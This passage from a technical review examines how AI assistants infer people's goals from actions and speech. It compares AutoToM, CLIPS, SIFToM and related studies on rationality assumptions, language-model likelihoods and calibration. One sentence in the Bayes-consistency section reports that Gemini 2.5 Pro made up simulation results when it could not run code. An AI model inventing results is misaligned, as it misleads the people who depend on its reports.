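With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 82.4% on five sets of questions about people's goals and beliefs, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 73.9% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. On a set that included conversations as well as actions, AutoToM scored 81.4% and GPT-4o 63.6%, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 82.6%. On another set, about people looking for things in an apartment, AutoToM answered 97% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 69% of those about goals, well below its overall average.

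The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed how AutoToM builds its model.

| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Language model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 82.4% | 10,000 | 27 |
| Cannot add variables | 77.5% | 9,300 | 24 |
| Uses only the last moment | 69.1% | 6,700 | 16 |
| Always uses the whole episode | 77.9% | 19,000 | 47 |

The last row is surprising because, if the probabilities were accurate, using more of the episode should not make the answers worse on average. This probably happens because each of the language model's estimates contains some error, and the errors build up as more estimates are multiplied together. CLIPS avoids this problem for actions because a planner calculates their likelihoods from explicit costs, although those costs can also be wrong.

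### Helping in a simulated home

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether AutoToM's inferences were useful to an assistant. In a simulated home, one agent set the table, put groceries in the fridge, prepared a meal or loaded the dishwasher. The assistant watched, inferred the agent's goal and joined in. The system used an existing planner to choose the assistant's actions, but it inferred the goal without one.

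AutoToM kept up to 20 possible goals. At each step, the language model estimated how likely the latest action was given each goal. The system dropped any goal whose probability fell below 10% and prompted the language model for replacements.

Over 20 episodes, each run three times, the helper sped up the work by 27.7% on average, so a task that took 100 steps alone took about 78 with help. The speedup was 6.8% for a helper that used GPT-4o to guess the goals and 6.3% for one that picked goals at random. The researchers did not test reasoning models because those models needed more than a minute per step.

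This is a larger world than those in the CLIPS tests. The rules for generating goals allow about 600 combinations of items, quantities and places, compared with at most 12 for CLIPS. AutoToM did not need a list of them, though it knew the four types of task in advance. The agent it helped never spoke, so the experiment tested inference from actions alone. The comparison with GPT-4o was also uneven, because GPT-4o proposed new goals at each step from the current situation and action, while AutoToM carried its best candidates forward. Some of the improvement may have come from remembering earlier evidence.

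### Certain but wrong

AutoToM's score rewards certainty, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose that one model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, using two hidden variables, and another gives the wrong answer 97%, using three. Their scores are

U = −0.673 − 0.04 = −0.713 and U = −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195

AutoToM would choose the second model, and because −0.195 is above the threshold, it would not look at earlier evidence that might correct the mistake.

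Zhang and colleagues give an example of AutoToM making a confident error. A chef called Kofi adds peanut butter to a soup, and an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste. Kofi goes on cooking, and the story doesn't suggest that he noticed. AutoToM assumed that he had seen the tomato paste and called it "highly probable" that he believed the soup contained it. A user could see the faulty assumption in the system's explanation and correct it, and AutoToM then gave the right answer. This is an advantage over a language model that gives only an answer, but it depends on somebody checking the explanation.

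AutoToM's score does not account for how probable each model makes the person's observed behaviour, which is a more standard basis for choosing between models. On that basis, a model that predicts Kofi will stop cooking would lose support when he continues, however definite its answer about his beliefs.

The rule still worked well on the benchmarks, where letting AutoToM add variables raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. This suggests that greater certainty often did come from a better model. But each benchmark question has one correct answer, and a good model of the episode should usually favor it, whereas requests for help are often ambiguous even to a perfect observer. CLIPS handled the ambiguous request for a red door well because it stayed uncertain about which gem the speaker wanted. An assistant that kept revising its model until it was certain could have opened the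 door that put one of the gems out of reach.

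## The assumption of rational actors and cooperative speakers

A complete world model would specify what a person can do. To infer a goal, the assistant also has to predict what someone with that goal would probably do and say. CLIPS bases these predictions on several assumptions about the speaker, and people break all of them in ordinary life.

| Assumption | Someone who breaks it | What the assistant may infer |
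|---|---|---|
| The speaker acts almost efficiently | Walks past the right cupboard while distracted | They want something further on |
| The speaker plans for both parties | Fetches everything alone because delegating doesn't occur to them | Their goal doesn't need the assistant's help |
| The speaker expects the assistant to follow the joint plan | Does the assistant's share as well, to be safe | They have a different goal |
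| The speaker mentions a few salient steps of the plan | Says "I'm exhausted" | The remark is an oddly worded request |
| The goal stays the same | Starts making tea, then decides on coffee | They probably still want tea |

### What one mistake does

Suppose the speaker wants goal A and has two available actions. The wrong action costs 2 more than the right one, and for goal B the costs are the other way round. A Boltzmann-rational speaker who wants A takes the wrong action with probability

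1 / (1 + exp(2β))

This is 0.12 at β = 1 and about 0.0003 at β = 4. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, these are also the probabilities of A after the mistake, so at β = 4 a single mistake lowers the probability of the true goal from 50% to 0.03%. CLIPS ignores hypotheses below 2% when it chooses how to help, so with β fixed at 4 it would act as if A were impossible.

The damage need not last, because a correct action multiplies A's odds by exp(2β), the same factor the slip divided them by. One correct action therefore cancels one slip at any value of β. The slip can still do harm if the assistant acts before the correction comes, or if the mistake is much larger than the evidence that follows it. Using up a key on the wrong door, for example, might make A so much harder to reach that its odds are divided by exp(12β). If each later step multiplies them by exp(2β), the speaker has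 to take six steps before the odds recover, and they never recover if the mistake puts A permanently out of reach.

### Inferring β, and the price of a low one

Uncertainty about β makes an assistant more robust to slips. If it treats β = 1 and β = 4 as equally likely, the same slip leaves A with a probability of 6% instead of 0.03%, because the speaker may be careless. CLIPS does this with 33 values of β. But when the speaker's behaviour lowers the estimate of β, every action becomes weaker evidence, including the correct ones.

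| β | Probability of A after one slip | Correct actions needed to take A from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 6 |
| 1 | 12% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1 |

A speaker who has taken six clear steps towards a goal may not need much more help.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves both sides of this trade-off. After a poor choice, the likelihood of the person's true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and a higher β also makes the observer more confident. The paper recommends choosing a low β when the right value is uncertain. In simulated gridworlds, fitting β to the behaviour of careless people worked much better than assuming β = 1. It also helped with short-sighted people, but not with optimists, who overestimate their chances of a good outcome. No single β describes an optimist well, because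 the best value changes with what the person wants.

Seven real people also steered through a gridworld with slippery controls and chose between pairs of routes. Fitting β improved what the program learned from their steering but made little difference to what it learned from their choices, which were almost perfect. The program can therefore need different values of β for the same person's steering and choices.

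Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on tasks where they already knew the person's objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without such a task. The Boltzmann formula contains β and the costs only as a product, so doubling every cost and halving β predicts the same behaviour. CLIPS could infer β during a task because the researchers had fixed the possible costs by hand, but the costs of a particular person's everyday actions, such as bending down to a low cupboard, are unknown.

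Some behaviour looks random only because the observer has the wrong model. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who sees only a few moves ahead and goes to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally. In simulations, this kind of wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself, and an observer who knew how a person was irrational could still work out what they wanted.

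### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the observer's model from SIPS, in which people plan only a little way ahead, by adding two kinds of error. A person can temporarily pursue a garbled version of the goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or can have a good plan but carry out the wrong action by accident.

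The researchers designed 16 episodes in Doors, Keys & Gems and 16 in Block Words, most of them with mistakes, and asked people to guess the agent's goal as they watched. After exclusions, they had data from 18 people for Doors, Keys & Gems and 27 for Block Words. The full model's inferences correlated with the average human judgment at 0.87 and 0.86, respectively.

In one gem episode, the player uses a key too early and locks the red gem out of reach, a mistake much like those in the SIPS tests. People inferred that red was the goal as soon as the first door opened, as did the full model. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards yellow, the only gem the player could reach without a key. In the "paer" episode, the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves than "pear" to build from "paer".

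The simpler models did well when mistakes were small. In the gem game, models that assumed only random action errors did slightly better than the full model when the player took a few false steps and corrected them. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model also did well with bad plans that took only one or two moves to undo. The full model's extra detail was most useful when a mistake was permanent or distorted the goal.

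It also required more computation and manual work. The program tracked 100 hypotheses per goal, compared with 10 in the speed tests of SIPS. The researchers had to specify what a garbled goal looks like, which in Block Words was a random reordering of the letters. A kitchen domain would need its own specification of what people mix up. Even the simple Boltzmann model needed retuning between two small games, since its best-fitting β was 0.125 for the gems and 2 for the words, a 16-fold difference. The researchers tried no value below 0.125, so the true gap may be larger.

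People could infer the goal despite a mistake without working out what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked the Block Words participants about mistakes, 70% noticed when one had occurred, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time.

### Adjusting the speaker between two small worlds

CLIPS needed a different model of the speaker for each of its two domains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the four sets of action costs only in the gridworld. They also gave β a different Gamma prior in each domain, choosing the one for VirtualHome "to match the less optimal actions taken in that domain".

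They also changed what a VirtualHome speaker might ask for. With equal costs, the best joint plan has both parties fetching items. But someone who has put down three plates and asks for "the forks and knives" wants the other party to fetch all six remaining pieces. The researchers therefore had the model generate requests as if the speaker would collect nothing more.

Each change was sensible, but the people who made it had also written the test and knew how its speakers behaved. The designers of an assistant for a stranger's home would have to guess which changes to make, or have the assistant consider all of them. Considering more values of β takes little extra computation, but each set of costs needs its own planning. The four sets in the gridworld covered only two uncertain costs, with two possible values each. Six such costs would give 64 sets, and with 12 goals the assistant would have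 768 planning problems instead of 12.

A looser model of requests needs no extra planning, but it makes the words less informative. For example, if the speaker may either share the work or delegate all of it, a request for two forks fits both a table for two and a table for four. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning typical costs from data and using more flexible models of how people divide tasks.

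### Speakers who don't plan for two

Because CLIPS assumes a joint plan, it can misjudge the goal of someone who works alone. Suppose a blue key lies beside the robot, and the speaker wants the gem behind the blue door. In the joint plan, the robot fetches the key while the speaker walks to the door. A speaker who forgets about the robot, or doesn't trust it, goes to get the key. This trip looks wasteful under the joint plan for the correct goal, so the robot lowers that goal's probability and becomes less likely to help, which gives the speaker another reason to work alone.

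The simulated speaker in the CLIPS tests could give up on the robot and continue alone, but the assistant's model of the speaker did not include that possibility. Adding a solo plan for every goal would roughly double the planning.

Another option is to assume a more strategic speaker, who chooses each action partly for what it will teach the assistant. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when that assumption is wrong. In its example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person, who is just trying to get somewhere, uses either surface equally often when both are allowed. A teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts at 50% and sees the person use the pavement, it should raise the probability that the grass is forbidden to 67% for a literal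 person and 100% for a teacher. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher therefore becomes certain when the evidence supports only 67%.

Milli and Dragan prove that this error is at least as bad as the opposite one in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff:

teacher, robot expects a teacher ≥ teacher, robot expects a literal person ≥ literal person, robot expects a literal person ≥ literal person, robot expects a teacher

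The first and last steps hold because a robot does best when its assumption is right. The middle step holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching when the robot is literal-minded.

They then used recordings of 60 people crossing a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. Even for this group, the robot designed for literal people inferred the safe colours slightly more accurately than the robot designed for teachers, though the difference was not significant. About 30% of this group fitted the literal model better. When the researchers simulated this mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot designed for teachers dropped to 90%, which explains only part of its poor result with real people.

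These results support how CLIPS models movement, because its speaker follows a plan without detours to send a signal. Its model of speech is only partly strategic. The speaker mentions useful steps but picks among them at random, so CLIPS may miss a hint from someone who deliberately mentions the one object that would settle the question.

### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Fitting the speaker model to more data would not necessarily fix these problems. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Their proof uses nine abstract observations, which can be recast as nine mornings in a kitchen. On three mornings someone makes tea, starting with the teapot twice and the kettle once. On the other six they make coffee, starting with the kettle twice and the grinder four times.

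Two models assign the same probabilities to a person's actions when making tea but different ones when making coffee. The first puts the probability of starting coffee with the kettle at 1/3, which matches the data, and the second puts it at 2/3. With equal priors on tea and coffee, when the person picks up the kettle, the probability of coffee is 50% under the first model and 67% under the second. The person was making coffee on two of the three mornings that began with the kettle, so the second model infers the goal more accurately even though it predicts the person's actions less accurately.

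It does so because two errors cancel. The equal priors don't reflect that coffee was twice as common as tea, and the second model's exaggeration happens to offset that error. CLIPS also uses equal priors over goals, so improving only its model of the speaker could make some of its inferences worse.

### Misheard and misspoken words

CLIPS receives the speaker's words as exact text, whereas a household robot has to hear them over a running tap. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SIFToM*, combined inverse planning with speech recognition in three steps:

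1. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the speech, and a language model turns the transcript into a task for the robot, with a probability.
2. If the task is possible and its probability is above a threshold, the robot does it.
3. Otherwise, the system infers the person's likely goals from their actions, works out which tasks they might delegate, and weighs each one by how well it fits the transcript.

In one demonstration, a person put a bowl and milk on a table and asked for the cereal. Whisper transcribed the request as "Can you pass the CD box?" No CD was in sight, and the system inferred that the person wanted cereal.

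For the main test, five people recorded 280 instructions for tasks in VirtualHome. The researchers made altered versions with background noise, synthetic accents or a word replaced by a similar-sounding one, for a total of 3,080 recordings. They also filmed 36 videos of a person preparing breakfast with a robot. The table shows how often each method identified the robot's task.

| Method | Simulated home | Breakfast videos |
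|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 44% | 64% |
| Whisper transcript only | 64% | 50% |
| Google's Gemini Pro, speech and actions | 70% | 64% |
| SIFToM | 74% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 100% |

SIFToM's errors were also less harmful than those of the other systems. In the simulated home, about 70% of its wrong answers were still useful to the pair, compared with less than 40% for every other system.

SIFToM considers the person's actions only when the transcript seems doubtful. If someone clearly says "forks" but means "spoons", the system accepts the request and the robot brings forks. The system also needs a complete list of goals in advance, which Ying and colleagues say limits it in more complex domains.

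### People who change their minds

CLIPS assumes that the speaker has one goal from start to finish. Suppose each step favours goal A or goal B by a cost difference of 2, with β = 1, and the speaker takes five steps towards A before deciding on B. The odds are then about 22,000 to one in favour of A, and the speaker has to take five steps towards B just to make the goals equally likely.

The assistant can largely solve this by allowing for changes of mind, as the best of Baker and colleagues' maze models does. If it assumes a 5% chance of a switch at each step, the probability of B reaches about 78% after two steps. The assistant can then never be completely certain, but in this example it can still reach 99%.

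A vague goal is a harder problem. Someone who wants the table to "look nice" may not have decided on any of the table settings the assistant is considering, in which case there is no true goal for it to infer. The assistant can also influence the choice. If it brings bowls, the person may decide to serve soup, and their next actions will seem to confirm that they had planned soup all along.

### When an approximate model is enough

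No model of people will be exactly right, so the method's prospects depend on how much error it can tolerate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give an encouraging answer. They represent what a person wants as a set of numbers θ and prove that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

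The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant c reflects how sharply the likelihood changes with θ. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the inference.

The main condition is roughly that, as someone values a thing more, an action that has become less attractive to them doesn't become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. They also prove that, without it, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inference badly wrong, but only if the person's behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees.

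They tested the idea with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then had an observer infer the pad's position from the program's play. The observer's error fell steadily as its model of the player changed from a near-perfect pilot towards the human one. This is good evidence that small errors in the observer's model can be harmless, though the observer had only one number to infer.

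The 2020 tests of SIPS also support approximate models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran it on simulated players who planned differently than it assumed. In the gem game, it ranked the true goal first 73% of the time when its assumptions were right, and 80% of the time when the player planned perfectly. It did much worse with erratic planners. In Block Words, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the player judged progress more crudely, partly because such behaviour gives less information about the goal under any model.

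An approximate model is therefore often good enough when the goals are far apart and the person has time to correct a mistake. Larger worlds tend to have goals that are closer together. In a maze with four gems, one wasted step rarely makes the wrong gem look best. Among the 3,124 table settings in the earlier example, many differ by a single fork, so picking up an extra fork is enough to favour the wrong setting. The speaker model would have to be more accurate to keep the same error rate.

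### What simulated partners can't show

Simulated partners can help check that an assistant's calculations work, but they can mislead researchers about which assumptions to use. When Milli and Dragan used their own model to simulate teachers, the robot built to expect a teacher did best, but it lost that advantage with real people who were trying to teach. The reinforcement-learning robot in Mangalindan and colleagues' construction study likewise worked well with a simulated partner but badly with people.

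Real people also respond to the help they get. They repeat themselves, take over, or accept the wrong plates because correcting the robot is too much trouble. Some studies of other systems, such as the construction study and a test of MindZero, include real people, but in the CLIPS experiments, people only judged recorded scenes. A real speaker who saw the robot heading for the wrong door would probably say "No, the other one", but CLIPS has no command for a correction.

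## Language-model probabilities as utterance likelihoods

In CLIPS, the speaker's words affect the inference only through the probabilities that a language model gives them under each command. The method therefore works only if the relative sizes of these probabilities are about right.

### From tokens to a likelihood

To score a sentence under one command, CLIPS puts the command and the example pairs (18 in the gridworld, 12 in VirtualHome) into a prompt and multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. It then averages the results over commands.

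Suppose the speaker says "Pass me the blue key". The numbers below are invented.

| Token | If the command is to hand over a blue key | If the command is to hand over a red key |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| me | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| the | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| blue | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| key | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.048 | 0.00053 |

The sentence is 90 times as probable under the first command, entirely because of the word "blue". If the speaker had said "Chuck" instead of "Pass", and the model assigned "Chuck" a probability of 0.0001 under both commands, both products would be a thousand times smaller but the ratio would still be 90. A language model's estimates of how people talk can therefore be badly wrong without changing the ratio, as long as they are off by the same factor under every command.

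Errors that vary with the command do not cancel. The examples that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give include "Hand me the blue key" and "Can you pass me the green and red keys?" A language model might learn the accidental link between verb and colour, and rate "Pass" twice as likely for a red key as for a blue one. The ratio in the table would then fall from 90 to 45, which would hardly matter. But if the speaker said "Pass me that key", the model would favour red by two to one, even though the command doesn't indicate a colour.

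Small errors of this kind multiply over long sentences. If the model overrates each token's probability by 10% under one command relative to another, the likelihood ratio between the commands is wrong by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 after ten tokens and 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 after thirty. A long explanation could therefore mislead the assistant more than a two-word request.

### When the probabilities are too sharp or too flat

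A language model can also rank the commands correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. Raising the utterance likelihoods to a power greater than 1 imitates this overconfidence, and a power below 1 imitates underconfidence. In the earlier three-goal example, the utterance likelihoods were 0.02 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.02 for C, while the speaker's actions favoured A over B by two to one. The last column uses the costs from the same example.

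| Power | A | B | C | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (underconfident) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | Unlocks the door on the way to A and B |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 | Unlocks the door on the way to A and B |
| 2 (overconfident) | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.02 | Fetches the key useful only for B |

With a power of 2, fetching the key has an expected cost of 11.3, compared with 12.1 for the door. The overconfident and accurate models rank the same goal as most likely, but the overconfident one leads the assistant to give up an action that would have helped with either goal.

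The distortion is larger if it affects each command before CLIPS takes the average. The likelihood of 0.08 for B was the average of three command probabilities, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.03. Squaring that average gives 0.0064, but squaring the three probabilities first gives an average of 0.0137, because squaring increases the best-fitting command's share of the total. If every command for A and C had a probability of 0.02, the posterior for B would rise to 94%.

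Errors also compound when the speaker says several related things. CLIPS multiplies the likelihoods of successive utterances, and the prompt for the second does not contain the first. Multiplying them this way is reasonable if each utterance adds something new, but people also repeat themselves, often because nobody has responded. The table shows the probability of B if the speaker says the same sentence up to three times.

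| Times said | Power 0.5 | Power 1 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 46% | 63% | 87% |
| Twice | 63% | 87% | 99.1% |
| Three times | 77% | 96% | 99.9% |

Repeating the request adds little information about the goal, so the probability should stay close to 63%. But saying the sentence twice squares its likelihood, which makes even an accurate model of single sentences overconfident. Including the earlier utterances in the prompt would help, because a language model usually gives a high probability to a sentence already in its prompt, whatever the command. Each sentence's score would then depend on the conversation, so CLIPS could no longer reuse scores across conversations.

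### Base models and tuned models

CLIPS uses base language models, which predict text and have not been trained further to follow instructions or give answers that human raters prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, for the gridworld and davinci-002 for VirtualHome. They wanted probabilities spread over many ways of saying the same thing, and they cite research showing that models with the extra training can be overconfident and concentrate on a few phrasings. Such a model may put nearly all its probability on "Could you please hand me the blue key?" The utterance "blue one, quick" then gets a very low likelihood, and the likelihood ratios between commands are less trustworthy in that range.

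The literal listener, a baseline that ignored the speaker's goal, needed sharper probabilities. In the gridworld, it used text-davinci-002, a tuned model. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time of the VirtualHome test, so the baseline instead used davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5 to imitate the tuned model's effect. This setting squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which roughly squares the likelihoods. CLIPS used the same base model in VirtualHome, but with its ordinary probabilities.

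Sharpening the likelihoods probably made up for a poor prior, since the baseline treated every possible command, sensible or not, as equally likely. The researchers made this adjustment for practical reasons and did not derive either setting from measurements of how people phrase requests.

OpenAI also closed access to curie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that since 4 January 2024 nobody has been able to reproduce their gridworld results exactly, although they expect davinci-002 to give similar ones. The method is unusually exposed to such decisions because it needs the probability of the speaker's sentence, and a chatbot returns only text. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate this probability, but a company that offers a model only through an interface decides whether to supply the probability. An assistant built on downloadable weights avoids this risk and keeps any correction its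 designers have fitted to that model.

The closest check against real speakers is *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduces models trained to predict the user's side of a conversation. The researchers gave several models a general description of what a person wanted, then measured how well each predicted the person's actual messages to a chatbot. The user models did better than instruction-tuned models. User models trained from a base model also did better overall than those trained from an instruction-tuned one, which supports the choice Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made.

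When the instruction-tuned Llama models wrote messages, they copied more words from the description than any other model, with an overlap of about 25% in the first message. In CLIPS, such copying would weaken the evidence from ordinary speech. If the command mentions plates and the speaker says "dishes", a model that favors the word "plates" will assign the sentence a low probability under that command, perhaps almost as low as under a command about glasses.

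However, the study's main measure was perplexity, which reflects how improbable the average token is under a model. Lower perplexity does not necessarily make the inferred goals more accurate. If perplexity falls from 20 to 15, a ten-token sentence becomes (20/15)¹⁰ ≈ 18 times as probable, but if its probability rises by the same factor under every goal, the posterior over goals does not change. The results show that user models and base models are better at predicting what people write, but not how well those models distinguish between people who want different things.

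### Consistency with Bayes' rule

Another test is whether a language model's likelihoods agree with its own changes of opinion. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, examined base models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters, on 6,460 cases. In one case, someone who has been discussing literature says "I prefer reading social observers", and the model has to predict whether their favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The researchers measured three things in separate runs:

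1. the probability of each author's name before the remark
2. the probability of the remark after each author's name
3. the probability of each author's name after the remark

If the model followed Bayes' rule, the log likelihood ratio from the second run would equal the change in log odds between the first and third runs. The gradient in the table is the actual change in log odds per unit of change implied by the likelihoods, so it should be 1.

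| Model | Parameters | Correlation | Gradient | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

With a gradient of 0.48, a remark with a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 typically changed the odds by a factor of only 16^0.48 ≈ 3.8. The gradient was lower for less probable remarks, and long or unusual sentences are usually less probable. The models may have exaggerated the likelihoods, or they may have given reasonable likelihoods but updated the odds too little. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it compares each model only with itself. If the likelihoods were exaggerated, raising them to a power of about 0.5 would roughly correct them.

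Raising the likelihoods to a power cannot correct the cases in which they pointed one way and the model's belief moved the other, which made up about a quarter of the total even for the best models. Larger models were more consistent (the correlations in the table had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size), so current models, which are much larger, may do better. However, neither larger models nor tuned ones were tested.

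For any given prompt, the token probabilities ensure that the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, but probabilities that a model writes out in its answer have no such guarantee. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for contradictions, such as rating a film more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios produced a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, produced one contradiction in 30 scenarios. Systems such as AutoToM, which gather their estimates over many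 separate calls, could therefore combine estimates that contradict each other.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models can update probabilities correctly. In their invented ProteinWorld, the model receives the prior, the full rules linking eight classes of protein to the results of six experiments, and then the results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, their answers were nearly exact, and Gemma 4 matched the ideal program. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct answers when it could run code, but made up simulation results when it could not.

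ProteinWorld, however, supplies the rules that determine the likelihoods. CLIPS already applies Bayes' rule with an ordinary program, and mostly needs help with the numbers that go into it. The same study's game of Twenty Questions is more relevant because the models had to supply their own likelihoods for each answer about a hidden animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten answers. But a model could be just as consistent with inaccurate likelihoods, whether they concern which animals swim or what people say when they want a fork.

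Training can also improve consistency, though it may not produce likelihoods that another program can extract. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that a model tuned towards Bayesian behaviour encoded priors, likelihoods and posteriors in its hidden states more consistently than a comparison model. But the accuracy with which beliefs could be decoded from those states did not predict how closely the model's choices followed Bayes' rule, and it was unclear whether the model used the decoded beliefs at all.

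### Rescaling and asking for a judgment

The simplest correction is to fit the power to data. Researchers would record people making requests, find out what each person wanted, and choose the power α that gives the true goals the highest probability. They would then test it on other recordings. Suppose the model favours one of two equally likely goals by four to one, and that goal turns out to be right two-thirds of the time. The true ratio is two to one, so

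α = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5

Estimating even this single number takes a fair amount of data. If the two-thirds came from 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 76%, which corresponds to values of α between 0.2 and 0.8. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 55 test problems in total and wrote the requests themselves. Using a single power also assumes that the model is equally overconfident about every kind of request.

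Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted such a power in a different setting, a program that searches the web to predict whether an event will happen. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, on a scale from 0 to 10, and did the same for the case in which it would not. If r₁ and r₀ are the two ratings, the result changed the odds by a factor of

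((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5))^α

Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 3.4 before rescaling, but only 1.5 with α = 0.35. The added 0.5 prevents a rating of 0 from making an outcome impossible and limits the ratio for any one result to 21.

Murphy tried eight versions of this method on 80 questions. The best values of α ranged from 0, where ignoring the evidence gave the best forecasts, to 0.35. Low values make sense when search results repeat the same information, much as a speaker repeats a request. The two versions that considered each result without any earlier evidence did best with α = 0.05, while the most accurate version, which considered earlier evidence, did best with 0.35. Because Murphy chose α on the same questions used for scoring, the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

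The most accurate version scored 65.7 on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. Murphy's main system, in which a language model revised its probability directly after each search, scored 70.4. Asking the model to state the likelihood ratio itself was worse than using ratings, because the ratios were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

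This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace token probabilities with judgments stated in words, but a page of search results is much messier evidence than a request like "Can you get the forks?" Nobody in the study was making a request, so it does not show how well a model can judge what a real speaker would say. The ratings are also attractive for an assistant because they work with any model that can answer a question.

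### Transferring a correction to a larger model

Training a language model on examples of human behaviour could correct errors that vary from one goal to another, which a single power cannot do. Large models are expensive to train, however. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, train a small model instead and apply the resulting change to a large one. They call the system a scalable Bayesian planner. For each possible action a, given a goal and a belief, it calculates

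P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_small, trained(a) / P_small, untrained(a)

Suppose a person wants wine and believes it is in the cabinet. The large model assigns a probability of 0.4 to opening the cabinet and 0.6 to opening the fridge. The small model assigns 0.5 to each action before training, and 0.8 to the cabinet and 0.2 to the fridge afterwards. Training multiplied these probabilities by 1.6 and 0.4. Applying the same factors to the large model gives 0.64 for the cabinet and 0.24 for the fridge, or 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling so that they sum to 1.

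The researchers trained the small model on 1,000 computer-generated episodes in a simulated apartment. They tested the system on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 two-choice questions about what people in similar episodes want or believe. All the language models in the table are versions of Llama 3.1.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained on the task | 65.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 75.7% |
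| 70 billion parameters, trained directly | 71.9% |
| 405 billion parameters, untrained on the task | 69.4% |
| 405 billion parameters, corrected by the 8-billion model | 81.3% |
| People | 93.0% |

The best earlier system scored 76.7%. Much of the improvement came from training a small model, and the transfer added nearly six points. When trained directly, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the small one. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding good training settings for large models. Adding the scores of the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, without subtracting the effect of the untrained small model, gave 74.7%.

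An error that depends on the goal can push accuracy well below chance. On questions about the goals of people who had just updated their beliefs, the uncorrected 405-billion-parameter model was right only 21% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because it consistently assigned a higher probability to the person's actions under the wrong goal. The correction raised its score to about 76%. The corrected model also scored about 80% in five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space, so the training was useful outside the apartment.

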